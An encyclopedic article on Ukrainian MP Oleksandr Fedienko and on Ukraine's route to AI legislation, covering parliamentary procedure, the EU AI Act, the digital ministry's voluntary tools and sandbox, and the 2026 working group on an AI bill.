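# Oleksandr Fedienko and Ukrainian legislation on AI regulation

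## Who Fedienko is and how Ukraine makes technology law

Oleksandr Fedienko is a Ukrainian politician who works on cybersecurity, communications and defence technology. He sits in the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's single-chamber parliament, for Servant of the People, the party of President Volodymyr Zelensky. He belongs to the Committee on National Security, Defence and Intelligence (the National Security Committee). The news agency Ukrinform, in *MP*, names him as chair of the committee's subcommittee on cyberspace security. Since January 2026 he has also co-chaired a cross-party group of deputies whose subjects include AI regulation. English-language sources also spell his name Fediienko or Fediyenko.

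Before entering parliament, Fedienko headed the Ukrainian Internet Association, an industry body. In May 2017, President Petro Poroshenko ordered internet providers to block Russian services such as VKontakte and Yandex. Fedienko told the Ukrainian News Agency, in *InAU*, that providers lacked the technical means to carry out the ban in full. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* repeated this objection in a call to revoke the decree. The ban also covered 1C, accounting software used by about 300,000 Ukrainian companies, by one distributor's count. Fedienko told The Moscow Times (2017) that he had "no idea what they're going to do without it".

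Fedienko's first documented post in parliament was on the Digital Transformation Committee, which handles digital policy and now also AI. The Verkhovna Rada lists him as the committee's deputy chair at a review of the 2017 cybersecurity law, where he said that "many issues need to be refined and improved". On 6 October 2022 deputies moved him to the National Security Committee, in a vote that Belousova's *The Verkhovna Rada changed the composition of the environmental and energy committees* describes as a reshuffle across several committees. The resolution passed with 228 votes, two more than it needed, according to NAKO's *The Verkhovna Rada updated the composition of the national security, defence*. He was still on the National Security Committee in February 2024, when the Verkhovna Rada's press service published *Oleksandr Fediienko* (2024).

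### From bill to law

Ukraine has no dedicated AI law in force. *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, by the law firm CMS, lists the general statutes that apply instead, including the 2010 law on personal data, the 2017 cybersecurity law and a 2022 copyright law that covers non-original objects generated by computer programs. No single regulator oversees AI. For example, parliament's human rights commissioner supervises personal data, while the State Service of Special Communications handles cybersecurity. Replacing this arrangement would require the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, to pass a bill.

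Deputies, the Cabinet of Ministers and the president may all submit bills, and a deputy needs no permission from the government. The paperwork is modest, judging by a bill on the electromagnetic spectrum that Fedienko was to present to the chamber. In a cover letter published by the Verkhovna Rada, the bill's sponsors invoked Article 93 of the Constitution and Article 89 of parliament's Rules of Procedure. They attached a three-page draft law, a four-page explanatory note, a ten-page comparative table and a one-page draft resolution.

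One committee then takes the lead. It examines the bill, may amend the text and recommends how the chamber should vote. Parliament's staff also review the bill. The Main Scientific and Expert Department wrote an opinion on the spectrum bill, as a letter to the National Security Committee shows (the Verkhovna Rada's *Щодо висновку ГНЕУ до ЗП 13140*), and the Main Legal Department can add comments. "Adoption of the draft law is a long process," Fedienko told Ukrinform about a bill to create military cyber forces. That bill was in its third year in parliament when dev.ua's *Bezugla blocked the vote on the bill on cyber forces* reported his complaint that a fellow deputy was keeping it from a vote.

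Deputies normally vote on a bill at two readings. At the first they adopt it "as a basis", which approves the idea and opens the text to amendment. At the second they adopt it "as a whole", and it goes to the president for signature. The gap between the two can be very long. Deputies have adopted a new data protection bill, registered in October 2022, as a basis. But Ukraine has still not fully aligned its law with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as parliament's Research Service noted in *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту*, a study of how Ukraine might legislate on AI.

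The chamber can also adopt a bill as a basis and as a whole in one sitting. The Digital Transformation Committee recommended this on 30 June 2026 for a small bill to add the Bureau of Economic Security to the list of special users of the radio spectrum (Verkhovna Rada, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації*, 2026). The Cabinet had submitted the bill in January, and on 24 June the Bureau wrote to ask for a vote. The committee approved a reworked text and picked one of its deputy chairs, Serhii Shtepa, to speak for it.

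At the same meeting the members considered a bill on innovation in the defence forces, on which they could only advise. They asked for changes to make the bill consistent with the law on protecting information in computer systems, and sent their opinion to the National Security Committee. Fedienko has sat on that committee since October 2022. It receives the military side of technology law, while general digital legislation goes to the committee he left.

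A law needs 226 votes, whatever the committees recommend. That is a majority of the 450 seats set by the Constitution, however many deputies attend, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The margin can be narrow. A bill on responding to cyberattacks, which brought Ukrainian rules closer to the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, failed on 12 March 2025, as dev.ua reported in *Lawmaker Fedienko proposes outsourcing the issue of cyber defense from the state*. It passed soon afterwards with 240 votes, a count that Fedienko confirmed to The Kyiv Independent.

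Most of the drafting happens outside parliament. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (hereafter "the ministry") shapes state policy on AI and prepares bills, which the Cabinet approves and submits. Under the government's action plan for 2025 and 2026, the ministry is to send the Cabinet a bill on AI in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Verkhovna Rada's Research Service. In practice, the work of the ministry and the Digital Transformation Committee overlaps a good deal, and by June 2026 a working group set up under the committee was already drafting AI legislation. Consulting opposition parties early can help a bill get the 226 votes it needs to pass. Volodymyr Ariev, a deputy from the opposition European Solidarity party, told the June meeting that bills had passed without trouble when the ministry and the committee consulted his faction during drafting.

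### Why EU law sets the target

Ukraine has been a candidate for EU membership since June 2022, and it has to bring its laws into line with the EU's before it can join. The EU's law on AI is a regulation, which binds people and companies in member states directly, without a national law. Ukraine is outside the Union, so its parliament has to write equivalent rules into Ukrainian law. Nobody can force deputies to vote for these rules, but the accession talks cannot finish if they refuse.

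Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the negotiations at the Verkhovna Rada committee's June meeting. Negotiators work through numbered chapters grouped into clusters. Digital policy falls under chapter 10, "Digital transformation and media", in the third cluster. Only the first cluster was open at the time, and Kachka expected the third to open that summer. Chapter 10 has two benchmarks, the EU's term for conditions a candidate must meet. The first requires Ukraine to match EU law on electronic communications, digital services and markets, trust services such as electronic signatures, cybersecurity, data, semiconductors, AI and audiovisual media. The second requires Ukraine to show that it has authorities able to enforce these laws.

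The government has set a target of December 2028 for AI in a national programme it approved on 1 April 2026. An official whom the stenographer did not name said the date is so late because, although parliament could pass a law sooner, the state needs time to set up a body to enforce it and to hire and train staff. The government prefers a single digital regulator built on the existing electronic communications commission, and the official was open to adding AI to its duties. Kachka stressed that the EU does not require a single regulator. He also said that finishing early would be welcome. The timetable has almost no slack, because the AI target falls in the last month of 2028 and, in the scenario he called more realistic, Ukraine closes all its negotiating chapters that year and joins the EU in 2030.

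Some deputies had doubts about matching the EU's AI rules. Kira Rudyk said that many European countries now regard the AI law as excessive, and asked whether the European Commission still expected Ukraine to adopt the same level of regulation. Kachka replied that this was a problem "for us" more than for them. He said that a country that wants to join has to match the rules as they stand, ideally all of them, without waiting for Brussels to loosen them. He acknowledged a trend towards revision through "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once, but suspected that new rules would replace the old ones. Viktoriia Podhorna, by contrast, argued that AI was moving so fast that a law written for 2028 would be out of date by the time it arrived. Citing job losses and disinformation, she wanted Ukraine to go somewhat further than the EU, or at least to change its rules in step with it.

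Kachka's answer to her was more permissive than his answer to Rudyk. He said he was speaking from some twenty years of dealing with the EU and no longer as deputy prime minister. He called the AI regulation a "facade" act and advised deputies to study what underlies it, namely fundamental rights, competition and state aid rules, and personal data protection. Ukraine could then, he said, present its own model, as long as it was compatible with the EU's system. This is hard to reconcile fully with a demand for near-complete conformity, and the Commission will decide what is compatible.

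Ukraine most clearly has a choice about who enforces the rules. The Verkhovna Rada's Research Service found quite different arrangements in the EU member states it compared. Lithuania made its existing communications regulator responsible for policing the AI market, the Polish government has proposed a new commission, and Spain has a specialised agency. A Ukrainian regulator built on the communications commission would be most like Lithuania's. The researchers favoured a mixture, with one coordinating centre for AI, independent supervision of personal data and a continuing role for the regulators of particular sectors. They also wanted parliament to finish the data protection reform first, or at least in parallel. Otherwise, they warned, Ukraine could have AI rules that formally match EU law but protect people poorly.

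### The EU AI Act

The law in question is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU AI Act. Its central idea is that duties should rise with the risk of how an AI system is used. This description follows the text the EU adopted in 2024.

The Act has four tiers. It bans a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only under strict duties. Limited-risk systems carry duties of openness, so a chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk, and the Act barely regulates it.

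Most of the law's obligations concern high-risk systems. A company that develops one must manage its risks throughout its life, use data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation, reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The company must check that the system meets these requirements before selling it and monitor it afterwards. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, would have to examine its training data for bias and give employers enough information to understand a ranking and overrule it. Employers also have duties, including putting a competent person in charge of human oversight.

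Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

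The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies and start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, including Ukrainian ones, whatever the Rada decides.

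Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Image-recognition software that only the armed forces use to find targets is outside the Act, but if the police adopt the same software to search for suspects, the Act covers that use. Even as an EU member, Ukraine could therefore decide for itself whether and how to regulate AI on the battlefield. Much of the AI that comes before the National Security Committee is likely to be of this kind.

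Fedienko's role in AI regulation is easy to overstate. The Cabinet approved Ukraine's first AI policy document, the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, in December 2020. The ministry then wrote the 2023 roadmap and the 2024 white paper, which set out how regulation would be introduced, and it holds the government's mandate to draft the bill. Fedienko had left the Digital Transformation Committee before the ministry published either document. As a deputy, he can submit bills, propose amendments, speak and vote, and each of these acts leaves a record. Any claim that he shaped Ukraine's AI rules has to rest on those records, because the offices he has held do not establish it.

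## The ministry's 2023 roadmap and 2024 white paper

The ministry presented its roadmap for regulating AI on 6 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The roadmap is a brief outline with few arguments. According to the ministry's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), business people, scientists and educators on its AI expert committee helped write the roadmap, and the committee arranged a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies. The ministry made its full case in June 2024 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024). Neither document mentions Fedienko.

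The ministry says the white paper is "analytical material" and not a public policy document as defined in Ukraine's law on law-making, so it has less authority than its title suggests. The paper was also a draft, and the ministry gave readers three months to comment and promised a final version that the state and business could both rely on as a guide to the coming rules. The Ukrainian original credits Hordii Rumiantsev with developing the text. The US Agency for International Development funded the work through two of its projects in Ukraine, one of which also had British support.

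The roadmap had five goals, including a "brand" for Ukraine as a digital nation. The white paper has three, which the ministry calls equally important: keeping Ukrainian AI companies competitive and helping them enter foreign markets, protecting people's rights, and integrating Ukraine with the EU. The ministry admits that the first two conflict, because every safeguard adds duties for anyone who builds or uses an AI system.

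The ministry proposed a bottom-up approach as a compromise. Companies would get voluntary tools for two or three years while the state learned how to regulate, and parliament would then pass a law modelled on the EU AI Act. Neither stage would cover defence. The ministry argued that restricting military AI would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage, since Russia would not do the same, and that any limits should come from international humanitarian law.

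### Why the ministry chose to wait

One reason was that the ministry thought Ukraine had almost no experience to build on in regulating AI. When lawmakers wrote rules for online shopping, they could borrow from existing trade law, and they had long been updating data protection law as records moved from paper to computers. The ministry saw no merit in Ukraine being among the first countries to regulate AI and preferred to "learn from other people's mistakes".

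The other reason was money. The ministry argued that a ban enforceable only in court is of little use online, because a discriminatory AI system will keep discriminating until someone orders it stopped. An AI law therefore needs a regulator that can act quickly, which requires funds, specialists and a separate law to govern the regulator. The British government planned to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI, and the ministry did not believe that Ukraine could find even a proportionate sum in wartime.

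The ministry chose EU law as its model mainly because Ukraine is seeking to join the EU, but it also made a commercial argument. It cited a study of Ukraine's AI industry in which 125 of the 219 companies surveyed (57%) had their headquarters abroad, and concluded that the industry mostly serves foreign markets. This inference is weak, because a company's headquarters may be far from its customers, and those customers may be American. The ministry's argument from the "Brussels effect" was stronger. A company that sells in several markets, including the EU, often finds it cheaper to build one product to the EU's standard than to maintain a laxer version for everyone else, so a Ukrainian copy of the EU's AI Act would add little to its costs.

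The ministry considered several other routes:

- **Relying on existing law.** The ministry discussed doing without a special AI law, but noted that the EU and many countries had concluded that binding rules were necessary.
- **Following Britain or Japan.** Both have large domestic markets and no accession commitments, so they can design rules around their own needs.
- **Copying the Act immediately.** The ministry called this "virtually impossible" without a regulator.
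- **Waiting for accession.** The Act will apply directly once Ukraine joins, but EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024 that they should not leave AI unregulated until then. They wanted a working supervisory body in place beforehand.
- **Relying on the Council of Europe's AI convention.** At the same meeting the EU side rejected this treaty as a substitute for the Act.
- **Borrowing from several countries.** The ministry feared that a mixture would make it harder to adopt the rest of the Act later.

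In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) also link the gradual approach to uncertainty over the EU's "omnibus" changes to the Act. The ministry chose this approach before the EU had adopted the Act, so that uncertainty can explain at most why the ministry has kept to it.

### The first stage

Most of the voluntary tools depend on an assessment of how an AI product could affect human rights. A company answers a set of questions and arrives at a rating of low, medium or high impact. The ministry did not want to invent its own method, so it planned in the roadmap to join the pilot of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, and then adapt it for Ukraine. The ministry warned that such an assessment takes more work than the privacy assessments companies may already know.

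The rating helps decide which companies get into the regulatory sandbox, where experts check a product against the full range of future requirements, using the EU AI Act as the benchmark. Because places are limited, the ministry planned to favour medium- and high-impact products and give some preference to small companies and start-ups. The sandbox was also meant to teach officials to evaluate AI products, which they will have to do once there is a law to enforce. For companies that did not get in, the ministry planned a legal advice platform, with recommendations based on the impact assessment and some free help from law firms.

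Labelling works like the list of ingredients on food. A developer fills in a web form about the system's training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions it can produce, and receives a label to put on its website. The developer decides how much to disclose, and the label is not a certification.

The remaining tools are soft law. General recommendations cover problems that arise across the economy, while sectoral ones cover a single field, such as journalism or health care. The ministry expects the sectoral recommendations to continue after the first stage, since even a detailed law will leave questions open. Codes of conduct go further because companies publicly promise to follow them and risk their reputations if they do not.

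The ministry also planned to have Ukrainian civil society groups screen complaints from users of large foreign companies' AI platforms and pass the serious ones to the companies for priority treatment. It borrowed this arrangement from the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google together held about 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms, and the ministry claimed that agreements with these four could cover the same share of possible human rights violations. There is no reason to expect violations to follow market share, and a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system may use no generative AI at all.

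### The second stage

The second stage is a Ukrainian law equivalent to the EU AI Act, with stricter duties for higher risks and a body to enforce it. The ministry left open which body that would be, but said it should be able to order companies to end ongoing violations.

Parliament could bring the law into force in stages. The EU had set no deadlines for individual provisions at the April 2024 meeting, and the ministry wanted to use that freedom. It expected to postpone mainly the provisions that impose duties on the great majority of AI systems.

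The timetable has slipped. Under the roadmap, the first stage was to last two to three years, ending in late 2025 or 2026. In his foreword to the white paper, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, ruled out mandatory rules for another two to three years, which moved the end to 2026 or 2027. Both documents schedule drafting to begin in 2024, as soon as the EU adopted the Act, and outline gradual adoption of its provisions up to 2027. The ministry's *Regulation* page now gives 2023 to 2026 as the period for developing the law.

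### An example: software that screens job applicants

The ministry gave automated hiring as an example of how AI can discriminate. Software that reads CVs and ranks applicants can learn the prejudices behind past hiring decisions if it is trained on them.

In the first stage no AI law applies to the company, but data protection law does, and it already gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Everything else is voluntary, and the company could go on selling the software without doing any of it. The ministry would like the company to assess the software's effect on applicants' rights. The assessment would probably produce a medium or high rating, which would improve the company's chances of a place in the sandbox. The company could publish a label describing the CVs it used for training and what it did to reduce bias. It could follow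 the ministry's June 2025 recommendations for developers, which have chapters on preventing discrimination and on human oversight. It could also sign the code of conduct, promising to use representative training data and to let people challenge decisions that significantly affect them.

In the second stage, the software would be a high-risk system if Ukraine keeps the Act's categories. Checking the training data for bias would become mandatory, and the company would have to show that it met all the Act's duties for such systems before selling the product. An applicant who suspected discrimination could complain to a regulator with the power to intervene. Parliament might give companies a few years before these duties took effect.

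If the company already has customers in the EU, it must meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems when they take effect there, whatever stage Ukraine has reached, because the Act covers foreign sellers. With an annual turnover of €2 million, it could be fined up to €60,000 for breaching them. The voluntary tools are then a cheap way to prepare for a binding law, though a good report from the Ukrainian sandbox would not replace the checks that the Act requires. A Ukrainian law that matched the EU's would add little work for this company, but far more for a competitor that sells only in Ukraine.

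### What existed by late 2026

Besides the recommendations for developers, the ministry has issued advice for the media and universities and, with the human rights commissioner's office, advice on personal data. CMS notes that the ministry's recommendations, including those for lawyers, are non-binding. The Public's *Ukraine is drafting a specific law on artificial intelligence* lists the results of the first stage as the roadmap, the white paper, a glossary of AI terms, the sandbox and an organisation for the ethical use of AI. The list does not include the labelling scheme or the legal advice platform.

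The ministry opened the sandbox with the Ukrainian Startup Fund in June 2025, 20 months after publishing the roadmap. It planned to run the pilot until October 2026, according to its *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups*. By 4 June 2026, more than 80 developers had applied and 15 companies had completed testing, according to the ministry's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox also accepts blockchain products, so the number of AI companies may be lower. Participants get a free legal, technical and business audit, which can include a check against the EU AI Act and a HUDERIA assessment. Some participants work in defence, the sector the ministry does not intend to regulate.

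The ministry has since made it easier to apply to the sandbox. Its *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* announced that teams with only a concept could now enter, and that applicants no longer had to submit certificates about bankruptcy and tax debts. The project team is due to send the Cabinet a report on the experiment by the end of 2026, according to the ministry's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution*. The detailed results of each test stay confidential, so the public will depend on summaries like the Cabinet report to judge whether the sandbox made products safer.

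### The companies' code of conduct

Fourteen companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and the taxi service Uklon, signed the ministry's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) on 16 December 2024. Its eight principles are risk management, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, awareness-raising and respect for intellectual property. Its substantial commitments include letting a person review and correct an AI system's decisions, and letting users contest decisions that have legal or other significant consequences. But companies promise to apply the code only as far as their internal policies and contracts allow, and they choose many of the measures themselves. The code does not cover national security or defence.

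On 30 June 2025 fourteen companies founded a self-regulatory organisation to oversee the code. They were the same companies as before, except that the software company Yieldy had replaced BlueBird. The founding memorandum, which the ministry published, requires every signatory to check its own compliance regularly, keep its staff informed and report at least once a year, by 31 January. The Centre for Democracy and the Rule of Law, a Ukrainian NGO, and the IT Ukraine Association run the secretariat, which reviews the reports and can issue a warning or demand corrections. The member companies can vote by majority to remove a signatory that repeatedly breaks the code or ignores the secretariat.

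Companies can easily meet the code's initial standard. In the first phase, a company counts as compliant if it has put at least one example of the principles into practice and described it in its report. On the report form, the company gives the titles of internal documents and the dates it last revised them. It does not have to provide test results or outside confirmation. It lists only the principles it worked on that year, so our Lviv company could report on its privacy policy and leave out whether its software ranks women below men, although the secretariat might ask why.

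The first reports, covering the second half of 2025, were due at the end of January 2026. Outsiders may find it hard to learn much from them, because the code requires companies to share reports only with one another. Companies must also give the public a yearly account of their work, which can be a blog post.

### The case against voluntary tools

None of this is binding, so a careless developer can stay away, and the companies most likely to join are those that already take the risks seriously. A law also had some public support. In a survey by the pollster Kantar quoted in the white paper, 45% of Ukrainians wanted a law on AI, 14% opposed one, and the rest were undecided.

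The ministry accepted much of this. It wrote that recommendations cannot replace binding rules, but that it had no better tool for now. It argued that introducing strict rules early would burden companies and leave Ukraine behind in technology, without protecting people much better. In its view, the state could not find all the offenders, let alone fine them or ban their products. If companies had time to prepare, it argued, more products on the market would meet the future standards, and people would be safer. The ministry said it was convinced that this indirect effect would protect people far better than an early law.

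The argument about enforcement is persuasive. A law without a regulator could well have punished only the few companies that officials happened to notice. The claim about indirect protection is much weaker. The ministry offered no evidence for it, and few companies have taken part since then. Fifteen have gone through the sandbox and 14 are in the self-regulatory organisation, in an industry where one survey alone covered 219. The ministry's own case for a regulator also counts against the first stage. It had dismissed a right that people can enforce only in court as ineffective, yet an applicant rejected by a biased program today can do little except sue or complain to the human rights commissioner about the use of personal data.

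By June 2026 the ministry considered Ukraine ready for a law, telling dev.ua that the country was "successfully passing the stage of preparation and self-regulation". Companies have had the time they were promised, but it is less clear that the state has used that time to prepare itself. The ministry stresses that the sandbox's experts come from the private sector, which may improve the audits but gives officials less practice in doing them. Ukraine still had no enforcement body, which is why the government's target date for AI is as late as December 2028.

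## Parliament's work on an AI law, 2025 to 2026

Parliament took up AI regulation by adding AI to the remit of its Digital Transformation Committee through Resolution No. 12350. The resolution passed with 287 votes, 61 more than it needed, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Rada decides to deal with AI*, an undated report based on a Telegram post by Holos party deputy Yaroslav Zhelezniak. It also replaced "telecommunications" in the committee's remit with "electronic communications", to match a newer law. The resolution gave any future AI bill a lead committee but imposed no duties on people who build or use AI.

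The government was in no hurry to provide such a bill. On 18 June 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that Ukraine "definitely won't adopt European acts word for word", as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) reported. He accepted that companies using AI and data needed some legal framework, and said that a forthcoming AI strategy would give the details. But he thought that Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need strict rules, and that the country still had time to adopt the EU's acts. This was not an outright refusal, since he was talking about wording and timing and did not name any provision of the EU AI Act that he wanted to leave out.

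Nine months later the European Commission gave Ukraine its accession conditions for every cluster of negotiating chapters. One condition was to align Ukrainian AI rules with the EU's, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The national programme the government approved in April 2026 calls for a separate law on AI. By June the ministry, then under acting minister Oleksandr Bornyakov, had announced a move from self-regulation to a binding law, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

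### The working group and its bill

A working group on the bill held its first meeting that month. It has more than 100 members, including deputies, officials, NGOs and AI experts from Ukraine and abroad. At the meeting, they discussed why Ukraine needs a law, the concept and structure of the bill, the future regulator and how to prepare the industry. Sud.ua places the meeting at the parliamentary committee, while dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* places it at the ministry. The group belongs to the committee, judging by what speakers said at two later sessions, but ministry officials sit on it and share in drafting the bill.

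Very little is public about what the bill says. Its stated aim is a "balanced" model that protects rights, keeps the technology safe and supports innovation, but almost any AI law could have the same aim. Sud.ua expects the bill to set mandatory rules for developers, suppliers and users of AI systems. The available information does not show which systems the bill would treat as high-risk, how large the fines would be or how far the text would differ from the EU's AI law.

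At the committee's session of 20 August 2026, Oksana Ferchuk, about a month into her job as digital minister in a new government, presented her plans. The opposition deputy Volodymyr Ariev asked whether she wanted to continue with the AI bill, and she replied that her interest was "one hundred per cent", according to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript. An official not named in the transcript added that the group was going through the bill section by section because it was rather large, and hoped to arrive as soon as possible at a "conceptual document" that could go further. So the group did not have a finished draft two months after its first meeting.

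Nobody had registered the bill in parliament by that date, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has since. Even if the ministry meets its fourth-quarter 2026 deadline, the Cabinet must still approve the text.

Committee members were also unsure who would submit the AI bill. They had earlier asked the government to submit all bills needed for EU membership, which the Commission also prefers, but they had decided to write this one in their own committee. The chair, Mykhailo Kriachko, said the group's job was to prepare a text that would pass, and it did not matter who registered it. He agreed that the finished text could be submitted as a government bill.

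The choice matters more than Kriachko suggested, because a government AI bill could lapse if the Cabinet fell before deputies voted on it, while a bill submitted by deputies would not. At the same session, Pavlo Frolov, a deputy from outside the committee, pointed out that a government bill on cloud services had counted as withdrawn once the previous Cabinet resigned. Ferchuk said that the ministry had updated that bill and would resubmit it.

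The European Commission also has to assess government bills. Deputy minister Olha Krevska said the ministry first asks other state bodies for their views and negotiates with business. It then sends the Commission an English translation of the bill, with tables comparing it to EU law. The ministry plans to have AI software prepare these tables and an expert check them. The Commission's assessment may take up to two months. A speaker observed that deputies could hardly change the text afterward, since they would have to send it back, and Krevska agreed. A deputy who wants to influence the AI law can therefore probably do more in the working group than in the chamber.

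To keep some control over this process, parliament backed a resolution requiring the government to tell the responsible committee the results of its consultations on a bill, Sud.ua reported. If the government consults on a text for second reading, it must involve the lead committee. It must also report to parliament every quarter on the national programme that includes the AI law.

### The regulator and the timetable

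By August 2026 the government seemed less sure than it had in June that a single digital regulator should supervise AI. Krevska described three arrangements in EU countries. Lithuania uses its telecoms regulator, the Netherlands uses a data regulator, and others divide the work among existing bodies, so that the central bank, for example, supervises AI in finance. The ministry was bringing in EU experts to compare the options.

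Krevska expected the law and its regulator to start working no earlier than 2028, which helps explain why the official dates seem to conflict. dev.ua reported a plan to create the law during 2026, while the national programme gives December 2028. These dates are compatible if the ministry finishes a draft in 2026 and the state can enforce the law two years later.

Parliament therefore has to decide when to vote. If it passed the law in 2027 but postponed the duties, companies would know what to prepare for, and the new regulator could train its staff on the actual law. But the EU might change its own rules in the meantime, and deputies would then have to amend the law before its duties had taken effect.

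### The Research Service study

The Verkhovna Rada Research Service's *Parliamentary Study on the Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) contains the fullest public advice on what the law should include. It appeared on 8 July, between the committee's two sessions. The study is not parliament's official position, and neither session's transcript mentions it.

The researchers propose three stages. Parliament would first modernise the law on personal data. Then, or at the same time, it would pass an AI law with the EU's risk tiers. Finally, it would adapt the rules to particular fields, including courts, health care, education, migration and financial services.

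They reason that the EU wrote its AI Act for countries where the GDPR already applied. The GDPR gives people rights against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It also gives extra protection to biometric data, such as the facial measurements that software uses to recognise someone. The AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of AI systems but does not replace these protections. If Ukraine copied only the AI Act, a company might have to document its software carefully while the people it assessed had weak means of challenging the result.

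The Verkhovna Rada's researchers point out that removing names from data does not fully protect people, because someone may be able to identify them again by combining several datasets. They recommend that developers assess the effects on personal data and fundamental rights together with the technical checks, and that the state link these procedures so that companies do not repeat work. For biometric systems, they want a clear legal basis, proof that the use is necessary and proportionate, time limits on keeping the data, and independent supervision.

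The study gives Italy as an example of rules for particular fields. Under an Italian law in force since October 2025, doctors may use AI to support diagnosis and treatment but not to replace medical staff, and employers must tell workers when they use AI in hiring or evaluation. The study also found that some Ukrainian institutions, including the Supreme Court's administrative office and the National Defence University, had written their own AI rules. It describes these rules as useful but no substitute for a law, because they bind only the institution that adopts them.

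The researchers' plan to reform data protection first is no longer realistic, because the AI group is already drafting. When Kriachko asked in August about the personal data bill, which another committee handles, Krevska had little progress to report. The ministry had planned a meeting with that committee's previous chair and now wanted to arrange one with the committee and the human rights commissioner. At best, the two laws will advance together.

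### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU has been revising its AI rules while Ukraine prepares to copy them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act. Its most important change for AI was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including hiring software, and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

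The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, so the Commission proposed delaying the rules until these standards or other guidance were ready. Even if they were not, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other amendments would extend some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones and remove businesses' general duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission's proposal kept the risk tiers and the military exclusion. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still had to agree on the final terms.

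Ukraine's own target of December 2028 falls after both of the Commission's final dates, so the delay gives Ukraine no more time but shortens the period in which its rules would lag behind the EU's. Under the 2024 timetable, a firm selling hiring software only in Ukraine would have faced these duties 28 months after its competitors in the EU, compared with 12 months under the Commission's later date.

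The amendments make drafting harder, however, because a bill based on the 2024 text could match an outdated version of the Act by the time Ukraine joins. According to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript, Viktoriia Podhorna, a member of the committee, told the June session that an expert who had worked on the Act expected it to need revision every two years. The working group can reasonably begin with the parts the Commission left unchanged, such as the risk tiers, and settle the dates and detailed exemptions last. Once Ukraine is a member, the Act will apply directly and the problem will largely disappear.

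### Should Ukraine copy the EU's rules?

Ferchuk told the committee in August that the EU regulates AI in a "very harsh way" and that this does not help companies develop products. She said Ukraine was in a "unique situation" because it had not yet regulated the field. But she said the ministry was obliged to prepare the bill and would do so, looking "carefully" at European experience. Fedorov had also objected to the strictness of the EU's rules, and neither of them proposed that Ukraine give up on joining the EU to avoid them.

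As long as Ukraine wants to join the EU, the accession argument nearly settles what the AI law should contain. In June Taras Kachka, then the deputy prime minister for European integration, compared the process to collecting achievements, where reaching the next level takes a certain percentage, preferably 100. Accession is a much weaker argument for passing the law quickly. Kachka also explained that Ukraine cannot close any negotiating chapter, including the digital one, until it meets the EU's interim conditions on the rule of law and corruption. Even a perfect AI law in 2027 would therefore not bring membership closer if court reform were late.

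Supporters of alignment also promise better access to the European market, an argument that Sud.ua repeats. Alignment would let a company follow one set of rules at home and abroad and consult a local regulator. The gain in market access is easy to exaggerate, since exporters have to follow the EU's rules anyway, and approval from a regulator in Kyiv would not replace the EU's checks unless the EU agreed to recognise it.

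The best reason not to wait is to protect people whom AI already affects, as an example from the August session shows. About 4,500 schools use Mriia, a state app. Ferchuk said its AI tools help to map a pupil's "educational path", showing parents and teachers where the child is falling behind. The deputy Kira Rudyk asked how the ministry protected the children's data. Deputy minister Valeriia Koval answered that the AI, for which the ministry still used Google, received no personal data, and that Mriia's own system matched the results to pupils afterwards. Another speaker asked where the matched data was stored and who could access it. Ferchuk said the system met the legal requirements for protecting personal data, and offered to explain the storage separately.

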